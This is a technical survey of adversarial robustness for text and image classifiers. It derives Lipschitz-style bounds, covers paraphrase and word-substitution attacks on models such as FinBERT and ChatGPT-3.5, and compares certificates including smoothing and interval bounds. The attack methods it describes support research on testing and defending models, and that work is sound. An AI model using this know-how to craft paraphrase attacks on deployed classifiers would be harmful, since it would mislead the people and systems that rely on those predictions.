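The contraction probably doesn't explain much of the system's accuracy. Before the first update, the image vector was already within 0.000002 of its fixed point on average, yet the update raised accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 54.5%. Since the image vector barely moved, most of the gain must have come from the new class descriptions. Accuracy also depended on the attack. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the system correctly classified 91.1% of the original images, 86.9% under a ten-step attack,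 and 73.1% under a hundred-step attack designed to handle the system's random image augmentations.

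## Measuring how far a paraphrase can move a classifier

The bounds in the last two sections need a value for K, the most that a model's scores can change per unit of semantic distance. For text, a proxy embedding usually defines that distance, but the classifier computes its scores from its own embedding. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) compares the two embeddings near a single text to derive the local value of K.

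### Two embeddings and one budget

The adversary may replace a text x with any text x′ whose proxy vector lies within a distance η of the proxy vector of x. Proxy vectors have length 1, so this limit is equivalent to a minimum cosine similarity. The target embedding is the vector that the attacked classifier computes just before its final layer. The adversary tries to move the target embedding far enough to change the prediction while keeping the proxy vector within η of the original.

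Text changes in discrete steps, so neither embedding has a slope at x. To define one, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe the neighbourhood of x with q continuous coordinates u = (u₁, …, u_q), where u = 0 is the original text and each coordinate stands for one kind of rewording. Most values of u don't correspond to any real text, and the coordinates are only a local approximation.

Let J be the Jacobian of the target embedding at u = 0. This is a matrix with one column per coordinate, which gives the change in the target vector per unit of that coordinate. Let G be the same matrix for the proxy. For small u,

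squared target distance ≈ ‖Ju‖² = uᵀAu, with A = JᵀJ

squared proxy distance ≈ ‖Gu‖² = uᵀBu, with B = GᵀG

The adversary's problem is then to make uᵀAu as large as possible while keeping uᵀBu at or below η².

### The largest displacement

A change of coordinates turns the budget into an ordinary ball. If B is invertible, let z = B^(1/2)u. Then uᵀBu = ‖z‖², and

uᵀAu = zᵀ(B^(−1/2) A B^(−1/2))z

Over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ η, the right-hand side is at most η² times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. This eigenvalue, λ*, is also the largest number λ for which Au = λBu has a non-zero solution u, which makes it the top generalised eigenvalue of the pair (A, B). So

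largest squared target displacement = η²λ*

Taking square roots gives ‖Ju‖ ≤ √λ* · ‖Gu‖ for every u, with equality in the worst direction. Because of that equality, no smaller constant satisfies the bound, so √λ* is the local Lipschitz constant from proxy distance to target distance.

Suppose u₁ replaces words with synonyms and u₂ changes the word order. Writing each matrix row by row, let J = (4, 1; 2, 2) and G = (2, 0; 0, 1). Then A = (20, 8; 8, 5) and B = (4, 0; 0, 1), and λ solves

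(20 − 4λ)(5 − λ) − 8² = 4(λ − 1)(λ − 9) = 0

So λ* = 9, and a proxy budget of 0.1 lets the adversary move the target vector by 0.3. The table compares four ways of using that budget.

| Rewording | u | Proxy distance | Target distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms only | (0.05, 0) | 0.1 | 0.224 |
| Word order only | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.224 |
| Both, in the worst combination | (0.035, 0.071) | 0.1 | 0.300 |
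| Both, with the word order changed the other way | (0.035, −0.071) | 0.1 | 0.100 |

As with rotations and shifts of images, testing each kind of change separately would understate the worst case.

Measuring the coordinates in other units changes A and B but not λ*. A different family of rewordings can change λ*, because it gives the adversary different directions to choose from.

### Rewordings that the proxy misses

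The derivation fails if some rewording moves the target vector but not the proxy vector. Suppose word order had no effect on the proxy in the example, so that B = (4, 0; 0, 0). The adversary could then change the word order to move the target vector without moving the proxy vector, and λ* would be infinite.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari handle this by adding a small constant ν to each diagonal entry of B. Their rule for choosing ν would give 0.002 here, which makes λ* at least 2,500. A ν ten times smaller would make λ* at least 25,000, so in such a case the result depends mostly on the choice of ν. They report that their experimental results stayed stable when they varied ν by a factor of 100.

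A large λ* shows that the two embeddings disagree, but not which one is wrong. As with K, a good classifier needs a large λ* wherever the proxy places texts with different labels close together.

### From displacement to a changed prediction

Moving the target vector changes the prediction only if the vector moves towards the decision boundary. With two classes, the final layer computes a score s = w · e + b from the target vector e and predicts according to its sign. If we scale w and b so that w has length 1, the margin γ = |s| is the distance from the target vector to the boundary.

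To first order, a rewording u changes the score by w · Ju. In terms of z, this is the dot product of z with B^(−1/2)Jᵀw, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most η√Σ_w, where

Σ_w = wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw

The adversary can reach this maximum in either direction. In the linear approximation, a rewording within the budget can therefore change the prediction exactly when

η√Σ_w > γ

Σ_w is never larger than λ*, because w · Ju measures only the component of the displacement along w, which cannot be longer than the displacement itself. So if η√λ* ≤ γ, no rewording can change the prediction, whatever the direction of w.

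That test can be much too strict. The table continues the example with η = 0.1 and a margin of 0.2.

| Direction w | Σ_w | Largest change in score | Can the prediction change? | Smallest budget that suffices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 9 | 0.300 | Yes | 0.067 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 0.224 | Yes | 0.089 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 0.100 | No | 0.200 |

The test based on λ* certifies none of these classifiers, although the last one is safe. The final column is γ/√Σ_w, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the attackability-adjusted margin. Multiplying the target embedding by 10 multiplies both γ and √Σ_w by 10, so the adjusted margin stays the same.

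If w keeps its original length, the logit gap can shrink by at most η√Σ_w, so η√Σ_w can replace Kr in the cross-entropy bounds. For example, if the gap is 3 and η√Σ_w = 1, the loss can rise from 0.049 to 0.127.

These results are exact only for the linear approximation. If the true change in score can differ from the linear one by up to ρ, the adversary can certainly change the prediction when η√Σ_w > γ + ρ and certainly cannot when η√Σ_w < γ − ρ. For small budgets, ρ is at most proportional to η²/β, where β is the smallest eigenvalue of B. Rewordings that barely move the proxy vector can therefore make λ* very large, and they also shrink the region where the approximation is accurate.

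### From one text to many

Let a(η) be the share of texts whose predictions the adversary can change within budget η, according to the linear formula. For any threshold Λ,

a(η) ≤ P[γ < η√Λ] + P[λ* > Λ]

A vulnerable text has either λ* above Λ or a margin below η√Λ, so the share of vulnerable texts is at most the sum of the shares meeting each condition. For example, if 5% of texts have λ* above 100 and 12% have a margin below 10η, at most 17% are vulnerable. Raising Λ reduces the share of texts with λ* above Λ but increases the share with a margin below η√Λ. Replacing λ* with Σ_w gives a bound at least as tight if the same share of texts exceeds the threshold for each.

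If the classifier is fixed in advance, a sample of 190 texts estimates a(η) to within 9.9 percentage points at every budget at once, with 95% confidence. If someone chooses the final layer after looking at the sample, the estimate needs a more general error bound, which grows with the dimension of the target embedding. For 768 dimensions and 190 texts, that bound is about 5 times an unspecified constant, so it is probably useless.

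A paraphrase that changes a prediction may correct a mistake rather than cause one. The worst-case error therefore consists of the texts the model already misclassifies plus the correctly classified texts whose predictions the adversary can change.

### The FinBERT experiment

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a 2019 model that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used a small Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. They drew 200 sentences on which all human annotators had agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. They set w to the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of the closest competing class.

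They chose the coordinates u in two ways. One setup represents each token as a probability distribution over the 30,522 tokens both models share. It starts with almost all the probability on the original token and shifts the distributions in 32 random directions. Because the resulting λ* is a maximum over only these 32 directions, it cannot exceed the true worst case for such distributions and may be well below it. But most of these distributions do not correspond to any text.

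The other setup uses real paraphrases from an existing attack, with a median of 35 per sentence, and treats each paraphrase as a direction. It covers 185 of the sentences.

| | Token mixtures | Generated paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 190 | 185 |
| Median ratio of λ* to Σ_w | about 110 | about 30 |
| Share vulnerable at large budgets, by the linear formula | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Since λ* and Σ_w measure squared distances, the adversary could typically move the whole target vector about 11 times as far as the score with token mixtures, and about 5 times as far with paraphrases. A certificate based on λ* would therefore require margins about 11 or 5 times as large as those required by a certificate based on Σ_w.

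The population bounds were nearly useless because both allowed every prediction to change before the budget was large enough for the adversary to use any paraphrase. The bound based on λ* reached 100% almost immediately as the budget grew, and the one based on Σ_w did so at a budget of about 0.2. No generated paraphrase was closer to its original than about 0.25.

The linear approximation also became inaccurate before that point. In a test with softer token mixtures, the actual change in score followed the linear prediction up to a budget of about 0.03, roughly an eighth of the distance to the nearest paraphrase, and then fell below the prediction. The formulas therefore described the adversary well only in a region that contained no paraphrases.

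The adjusted margin still ranked sentences well. Its rank correlation with the smallest proxy distance at which a paraphrase changed FinBERT's prediction was 0.58. It also predicted which sentences would flip within the median budget with an AUC of 0.91, which means that in 91% of pairs of one sentence that flipped and one that did not, the flipped sentence had the smaller adjusted margin.

This test is easier than it looks, because the adjusted margin was computed from the same paraphrases whose effects it predicted. The calculation already includes each paraphrase's target vector, which determines FinBERT's prediction. A harder test would compute the adjusted margin from some paraphrases and predict the effects of others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also do not report how well the ordinary margin would have ranked the sentences.

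Every flip needed a larger budget than the adjusted margin predicted. This is almost guaranteed in the paraphrase setup, because the linear adversary can use any single paraphrase unchanged and so needs no more budget than the real adversary (apart from the effect of ν and of flips to the third class). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend the adjusted margin for ranking texts by vulnerability, not for predicting the budget at which each one flips.

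### Why a failed search proves little

A paraphrase that stays within the budget and changes the prediction proves that the model is vulnerable on that text. If a search finds no such paraphrase, the model may still be vulnerable to one that the search didn't try. The FinBERT results show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of sentences for which a search found a paraphrase that changed the prediction at the largest budgets.

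| Paraphrases tried per sentence | Share with a successful attack |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.31 |
| All available (median 35) | 0.39 |
| Linear formula | 0.97 |

Testing only four paraphrases per sentence would have found no attack on 89% of the sentences, but the full set contained an attack for almost a third of those.

The full search gives a lower bound on the robustness gap. FinBERT originally misclassified 10 of the 200 sentences, and the search flipped about 72 more, so the worst-case error is at least 41%, against an ordinary error of 5%. This assumes that the paraphrases preserve the sentiment. The search used proxy distance to filter for meaning, so some of the flips may be correct responses to a changed meaning.

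The linear adversary can combine paraphrases in ways that no text can, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.97 does not mean that the search missed attacks on 58% of the sentences. Suppose two paraphrases are each about 0.3 from the original and 0.02 from each other, and they lower the score by 0.1 and 0.3. The difference between them lowers the score by 0.2 at a proxy cost of 0.02. Ignoring ν, the linear adversary can scale this difference up 15 times and lower the score by 3 within a budget of 0.3, ten times as much as the stronger paraphrase does.

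The number of sentences in the rank correlation is harder to reconcile with 0.39. The correlation covers 184 sentences, nearly all of the sentences, and for each of them some paraphrase changed FinBERT's prediction. Most of these changes must have either required more than the largest budget in the search or been to a class other than the closest rival, which the search did not count.

Testing more texts gives a tighter bound on how often a particular search succeeds, but a better search may still succeed often. If a search finds no attacks on n randomly chosen texts, its true success rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1.6% for 190 texts.

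A failed search would count as evidence of robustness if its candidates covered the whole proxy ball. Suppose every point of a slightly smaller ball, of radius η − δ, is within δ of some candidate. Then, in the linear approximation, the search finds a change in score of at least (η − 2δ)√Σ_w. If δ is a tenth of η, this change is at least 80% of the worst case. But in 32 dimensions, by a comparison of volumes, such a cover needs at least 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰, candidates.

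Searching only along the direction that changes the score fastest takes far less computation. Five evenly spaced points along that line reach at least 90% of the worst case, but paraphrases that lie on it are hard to find. In the FinBERT experiment, the candidate paraphrases typically left a gap along the line of at least 83% of the budget.

### Knowledge continuity

*Knowledge continuity* is an alternative to a Lipschitz constant that Sun and colleagues propose for inputs with no natural distance. It uses distances between vectors in one of the model's own hidden layers, and it averages over pairs of inputs instead of taking the worst pair. Let h(x) be the hidden vector of x and ℓ(x) the loss on x with its correct label. The volatility of an input x is

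σ(x) = E[|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| / d(h(x), h(x′))]

where the average runs over other inputs x′ from the data. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if the average of σ(x) over all x is below ε.

For example, three inputs might have hidden values 0, 1 and 1.5 and losses 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. Dividing the difference in loss by the difference in hidden value for each pair gives ratios of 0.1, 1.27 and 3.6. The average volatility is their mean, 1.66, and the Lipschitz constant of the loss on these inputs is their maximum, 3.6.

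Averaging over real data has an advantage for text. Most points in a hidden layer correspond to no text, and some inputs have no correct label. Such points can make a Lipschitz constant large, but the average excludes them. The average can also be finite when the model has no Lipschitz constant, as with ordinary attention.

Sun and colleagues also state a probabilistic guarantee. Take a reference set of inputs and consider all inputs within hidden distance r of it. According to their result for unbounded hidden spaces, the share of these whose loss differs by more than t is at most

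εr / (t(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the reference set.

This cannot be true in general. Suppose 1% of inputs have a loss near 1, and the reference set is another 0.01% that have a loss near 0 and lie 0.5 away from that group. All other inputs have a loss near 0 and lie 10 away from both groups. Nearly all pairs with different losses are 10 apart, so the average volatility is just below 0.002. With r = 1 and t = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 0.4%, but 99% of the inputs within distance r of the reference set have a loss that differs from the reference set's by about 1. The proof needs a lower limit on how many inputs lie near the reference set. The inequality it uses for this applies only when r is more than 59% of the largest distance in the hidden space.

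Markov's inequality does give a weaker bound. If we draw two inputs at random from the data, the probability that they are closer than r and differ in loss by more than t is at most εr/t. This bound does little to limit an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random. If one pair in 10,000 has a ratio of 1,000 and all other pairs have a ratio of 1, the average is only 1.1, but the adversary can look for the exceptional pair. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover attacks with inputs unlike the data.

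Volatility also depends on the scale of the hidden layer. If we multiply the hidden vectors by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the model gives the same outputs, but its volatility falls to a tenth. Even a low volatility does not limit how far a paraphrase can move the hidden vector, which λ* measures.

The evidence that volatility predicts attack success is weak. Sun and colleagues averaged volatility across the layers of each of seven language models and compared it with TextFooler's success rate against that model on film reviews. Average volatility explained 35% of the variance in success rate (R² = 0.35). With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in six if the two were unrelated. Adding the models' size and type raised R² to 0.48, but that regression has five predictors for seven models.

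The results are better when volatility serves as a penalty during training. The table gives accuracy on film reviews without and with the penalty.

| Model | Original reviews | Under TextFooler | Under BERTAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 93.6% → 94.8% | 47.9% → 75.1% | 45.2% → 84.9% |
| GPT-2 | 93.6% → 94.9% | 63.9% → 87.8% | 54.9% → 90.6% |
| T5 | 93.7% → 94.9% | 53.9% → 89.3% | 39.3% → 91.3% |

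The penalty greatly reduced the success of both attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. However, each attack searched only a limited number of paraphrases, with TextFooler allowed at most 300 queries per text, so a stronger attack might find more errors. On ANLI, a harder test in which people wrote examples to mislead earlier models, most of the gains were a few percentage points or less.

### Bounded sensitivity of language model outputs

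A language model that writes text has no single score to protect, but we can still measure how much its output distribution changes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, defines a stability measure for this purpose. It fixes a reference response, usually the model's own answer to the original prompt x. At each token of that response, it compares the model's next-token probabilities given x with those given a changed prompt x′. The average difference over all tokens is D(x, x′). If the comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, D is between 0 and 1. The stability of the model is

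R = 1 − E[max over x′ in S(x) of D(x, x′)]

So 1 − R is a worst-case loss, where the loss is how far the model's output moves from its original output. The ordinary loss is 0 because an unchanged prompt gives an unchanged distribution, so 1 − R is also the robustness gap.

Maloyan proves that bounded local sensitivity is enough for stability. If D(x, x′) ≤ K · d(x, x′) for every prompt x and every x′ within distance r of it, then

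R ≥ 1 − Kr

For example, if each edit can change D by at most 0.02 and the adversary may make five edits, R is at least 0.9. The thesis describes the proof as a direct substitution into the definition. The result is the additive bound with an ordinary loss of zero.

The converse holds only on average, so individual prompts may still be very unstable. If R = 0.95, the mean worst-case change is 0.05, which means at most 10% of prompts can have a worst-case change above 0.5.

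Applying the bound requires a K that holds for every prompt and every permitted change, and the thesis does not compute one for a real model. Even measuring D requires the model's next-token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. The thesis therefore reports attack success rates instead of R in its experiments.

A model with high stability can still change its answer when a prompt is paraphrased. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 on the original prompt, and a paraphrase reverses them. The divergence is only 0.0003, but a model that always picks the most likely token switches from "yes" to "no". Later tokens may then differ completely, and D does not capture this because it compares the two prompts along the same reference response. Maloyan leaves open whether R can limit the probability of a harmful output.

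## Estimating worst-case loss by search and by certificate

Most semantic sets have too many members to try, so nobody can compute the worst-case loss over them exactly. A search can still bracket it from below and a certificate from above. For accuracy the order is reversed:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a model keeps 75% accuracy under attack and has a certificate for 74% of inputs, its worst-case 0-1 loss is between 25% and 26%. Without certificates, the loss could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, and we can't tell whether the model is fragile or the certification method is weak.

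Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified inputs that the model also classifies correctly. They add that deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so practical certificates use somewhat loose bounds that are faster to compute.

### Searching the parameters of a transformation

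A grid works for a rotation and two shifts but soon becomes too large as parameters are added. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, use gradients instead. Their attack changes an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in turn. It runs projected gradient descent on each parameter, clipping any value that passes its limit. With a limit of 10 degrees, for example, a 3-degree step up from 8 degrees ends at 10.

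The order of the operations matters too. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network kept 63.5% accuracy when the order was random, but only 47.8% when the attack also searched for a damaging order. Using a random order would have understated the worst-case loss by about 16 points, much as trying only a few paraphrases did for FinBERT.

### Smoothing over the parameters

Randomised smoothing can certify such sets if the noise goes into the parameter that the adversary controls. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, developed this approach for many image transformations. For brightness it works as follows:

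1. Make many copies of the image and shift the brightness of each by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, and predict the class with the most votes.
3. From the votes, compute a lower limit p on the probability of the winning class that holds with high confidence.
4. Work out how far an adversary could shift the brightness before the winning class might lose its majority.

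The last step relies on brightness shifts being additive. If the adversary shifts the image's brightness by α and the defence then shifts it by a random ε, the total shift is α + ε, so the attack only moves the centre of the noise.

Suppose σ = 0.3 and p = 0.9. In the worst case, the network is right whenever the total shift is below 0.384 and wrong above it, since a normal variable with this σ is below 0.384 in 90% of cases. If the adversary adds 0.2, the random part must be below 0.184, which happens 73% of the time, so the vote still goes the right way. The winning class keeps its majority for every shift smaller than

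σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.384

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Neither the pixel distance nor the network's Lipschitz constant appears in this limit.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with some other parameter. Brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and shifts by whole pixels qualify, and so does their combination. Blur can only increase, so exponential noise suits it better than normal noise. At p = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, exponential noise certifies changes up to 1.61, compared with 1.28 for normal noise.

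The guarantee is probabilistic because the votes are a sample. Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error per certificate and use 100,000 votes for resolvable transformations. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ.

### The cost of interpolation

Rotation is not resolvable, because blending pixels twice makes two 15-degree rotations slightly different from one 30-degree rotation. Li and colleagues instead sample many angles across the permitted range and smooth with ordinary pixel noise at each one, which gives every sampled image a certified L₂ ball. If the balls cover all the images at the angles in between, the certificate holds for the whole range.

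Checking the coverage requires a Lipschitz constant for the rotation, not for the network. The image's pixel values limit how fast the squared distance between two rotated copies can change with the angle. Suppose the limit is 10 per degree, and the squared distance to a sampled image is 0.048 at one angle and 0.052 at another 0.001 degrees away. Between these two angles, the squared distance can't exceed 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055.

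The balls are small, so the angles have to be close together. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the method uses 556 angles, with 200 finer steps between neighbouring angles to check the distances. With up to 10,000 votes per angle, one image could need more than 5 million network evaluations, although the program stops early when the outcome is clear.

The table gives results for 500 ImageNet pictures. The middle column shows the smoothed classifier's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks that Li and colleagues tried. The last column shows the same for an undefended network, which classified 74.4% of the original pictures correctly.

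| Permitted changes | Certified | Under attack | Undefended, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shifts up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| All four, within smaller limits | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
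| Rescaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

For brightness, the lower bound from search and the upper bound from the certificate are nearly equal. Performance drops much more for rotation and rescaling, mainly because the network has to classify images covered in pixel noise. The undefended network did better than the smoothed one under the rescaling attack. The undefended network has no certificate, but the attack had only one parameter to search, so it probably came close to the worst case.

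### General Lipschitz

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) derives certificates for resolvable transformations from the slope of the smoothed classifier. Let h(β) be the probability that the smoothed classifier gives to the correct class when the adversary's parameter is β. Smoothing limits how fast h can change with β, whatever the underlying network, and the limit depends on h. For normal noise with σ = 0.3, h can fall by at most 1.33 per unit of brightness when h = 0.5, and by at most 0.585 when h = 0.9.

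An ordinary Lipschitz bound uses the steepest slope everywhere. Under that bound, the probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 after a shift of 0.4/1.33 = 0.30. Korzh and colleagues instead add up the small shifts allowed by the slope limit at each probability between 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 0.384, the same as TSS.

Their theorem covers any smooth path of parameters from "no change" to β. It bounds the slope of h by a product p(h) · g(β), where p depends only on the current probability and g only on the parameter. If ξ is the integral of 1/p, then ξ(h) changes along the path at a rate of at most g. The prediction is safe along the whole path if

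total of g along the path < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h₀)

where h₀ is the smoothed probability for the original image and must be above one half.

When no formula for the slope limit exists, a program estimates it by constructing the worst possible network. It draws random transformed images and computes how quickly the probability density of each one changes with β. It then sorts the images by this rate and counts the top ones as correctly classified by this hypothetical network, until their share equals h. The program has to do this only once per transformation, and the resulting curves apply to every image. The estimate has some numerical error, which shrinks with more samples.

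Korzh and colleagues also ran TSS on several ImageNet sets. A dash means that they give no figure for it.

| Permitted changes | General Lipschitz | TSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Blur, radius 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Shifts up to 56 pixels each way | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness ±0.4, contrast 0.6 to 1.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness ±0.2, shifts up to 56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, shifts up to 25 pixels | 9% | – |
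| The same contrast, brightness ±0.2, shifts up to 15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Small changes in shift, blur, brightness and contrast | 20% | – |

Combining contrast with shifts makes certification fail much more often. Korzh and colleagues explain that the combined noise is so strong that the correct class often gets less than half of the votes, which makes a certificate impossible.

The comparison with TSS depends on the experimental setup as well as the theorems. Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels, while Korzh and colleagues measured 28% for the same method on a smaller set of shifts. In the four-way combination, Li and colleagues certified 32.8% with mostly wider limits than those in the last row. Differences in training, noise and the number of votes probably account for much of the gap. Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 votes per image, and with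 normal noise even a unanimous vote of that size certifies a radius of only about 2.4σ.

### Interval bounds for word substitutions

Text has no angle or brightness to randomise, but *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* showed early on that a certificate could still cover every variant its word lists allow, a median of 10^31 per IMDB review. The paper uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take.

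For each position in the text, the calculation finds the smallest and largest value of every coordinate over the vectors of the permitted words, which gives a box around those vectors. It then uses the limits on each layer's inputs to compute limits on its outputs. For a weighted sum, the maximum uses an input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. At the last layer, the result is an upper limit on the loss over all variants. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, not with the number of variants.

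The limits can be very loose. Suppose a position allows two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer adds the two coordinates. The sum is 1 for either word, but the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the calculation gives a range from 0 to 2. This looseness can build up from layer to layer.

Training can remove much of the looseness in the upper limit on worst-case loss. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* trains on a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and this upper limit, starting with tiny boxes and growing them to full size. The model also learns to transform the word vectors so that interchangeable words fit tightly into a box. Without this step, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy.

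The table gives results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic search that keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly changes and recombines them.

| Training | Certified | Under attack | Worst-case 0-1 loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 92.1% to 99.9% |
| With four random variants of each review | 0.3% | 35.2% | 64.8% to 99.7% |
| On the interval bound | 74.2% | 75.0% | 25.0% to 25.8% |

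For the last network, the bracket is less than a point wide. That network classified about 81% of the original reviews correctly, so its robustness gap is only 6 or 7 points, but the normally trained network classified 89% of them correctly. The network trained on the bound got only 86% of its training reviews right, which suggests that the training objective limited its accuracy, rather than a shortage of data.

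The second row is harder to interpret. Training on random variants clearly helped against this attack, but the bracket is so wide that a better search might erase most of the measured gain. Certificates were much faster to compute than attacks. For the robustly trained network, 1,000 reviews took five seconds to certify and over three hours to attack.

The method also worked on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A small network with attention had 72.4% certified accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack. Interval bounds can handle attention, even though it has no global Lipschitz constant, because the boxes are finite.

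Later work has mostly extended certificates to other kinds of change and to larger models. According to a 2025 paper on certificates for character edits, verifiers can now handle synonym substitution in transformers. The paper extends certificates to insertions and deletions, which interval bounds cannot represent directly because these edits change the length of the text.

### Certificates for character edits

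*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant per character edit. The Levenshtein distance is a metric (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026), but it applies only to strings, and the layers of a network pass on sequences of vectors. *Certified Robustness* therefore uses a related distance, ERP, in which deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the total and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. For suitably encoded characters, ERP equals the Levenshtein distance.

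Each layer of a convolutional network then has a Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, and the product of these constants is an upper bound K on how much one edit can change a logit gap. If the gap is 2.5 and K = 1, two edits cannot change the prediction. To keep K at 1 or less, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, both during and after training.

For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also try every possible string, up to 85,686 for a news text. We therefore know the true worst-case accuracy and can check both bounds against it. The table covers the best setting on AG News, a collection of news texts, where the model classified 74.8% of the unedited texts correctly.

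| Method | One edit | Two edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 62.2% | 46.5% |
| Exhaustive search | 62.1% | Too slow |
| Lipschitz certificate | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Interval bounds | 29.1% | Not applicable |

The attack was off by about 0.1 percentage points and the Lipschitz certificate by 23. On one IMDB model, the Lipschitz certificate gave 31.4% and interval bounds gave 61.5%, against a true value of 67.4%. But the Lipschitz certificate was much faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per news text, compared with around half a minute for the other two methods that cover every string.

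Keeping K small also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, an unconstrained network reached 89.0% accuracy with a K of 2,850 and no certificates. With K held at 1, accuracy was between 63% and 67%, depending on the norm, and certified accuracy was between 7% and 11%. A heavy penalty on K instead produced a nearly constant classifier with 55.7% certified accuracy, so comparing these constrained models by certified accuracy alone would favour the one whose output barely depends on the text.

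Long texts were easier to certify, probably in part because the network sums its features over all positions, so the margin can grow with length while the effect of one edit stays the same. The method does not cover transformers, whose tokenizers group characters before the first layer.

### Clustered synonym substitution

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can also be used on large language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify answers against changes to a limited number of words. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. A program then creates 1,000 variants by keeping the words at some random positions and replacing the others with synonyms. It groups the variants by meaning, discards all but the largest group, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers to the remaining variants.

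The certificate depends on how often a word changed by the adversary lands in a position that the program keeps. If the shortened text has n words, the program keeps s of them and the adversary changes d, the probability that at least one changed word is kept is

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Each class's share of the vote can then change by at most γΔ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to reflect how well the synonyms restore the meaning. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the winning share minus γΔ stays above one half.

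With n = 10, s = 3 and a winning share of 0.9, changing one word gives Δ = 0.3 and changing two gives Δ = 0.53, so the certified radius is one word when γ = 1. It is three words when γ = 0.5, so the radius depends on γ as much as on the votes.

On ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for SST-2, 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. An earlier method that masks words without replacing them achieved 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Clustering added only about 0.1 words to each average.

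These radii are less secure than the theorem suggests. The radius applies to the shortened text, and a single change to the original could alter which words the language model keeps. The bound also assumes that a changed word has no influence once the program replaces it. That is true of a mask but not of a synonym, which depends on the word it replaces. The adversary can also influence the filtering by cluster.

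Wang and colleagues also ran two attacks, but on another model, Vicuna. Vicuna classified 91.0% of the original SST-2 texts correctly, and the stronger attack succeeded 41.3% of the time. Because the certificates and the attacks concern different models, together they don't bound either model's worst-case loss from both sides.

### Lipschitz constants and the width of the bracket

Only the certificate for character edits multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. It was far from the exact answer on AG News and IMDB, although interval bounds, which use no Lipschitz constant, were even looser on AG News. The General Lipschitz method bounds the slope of the smoothed classifier, which stays moderate even if the underlying network is very steep. TSS needs a Lipschitz constant only for transformations that interpolate. CluCERT's formula also amounts to a Lipschitz bound, since with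 γ = 1 in the example above, each changed word can move the vote by at most 0.3.

The gap between the search and certificate estimates is usually small only when the model was trained for the certificate. With interval bounds, the gap was under one point for the network trained with those bounds and about 35 points for the network trained with random variants.

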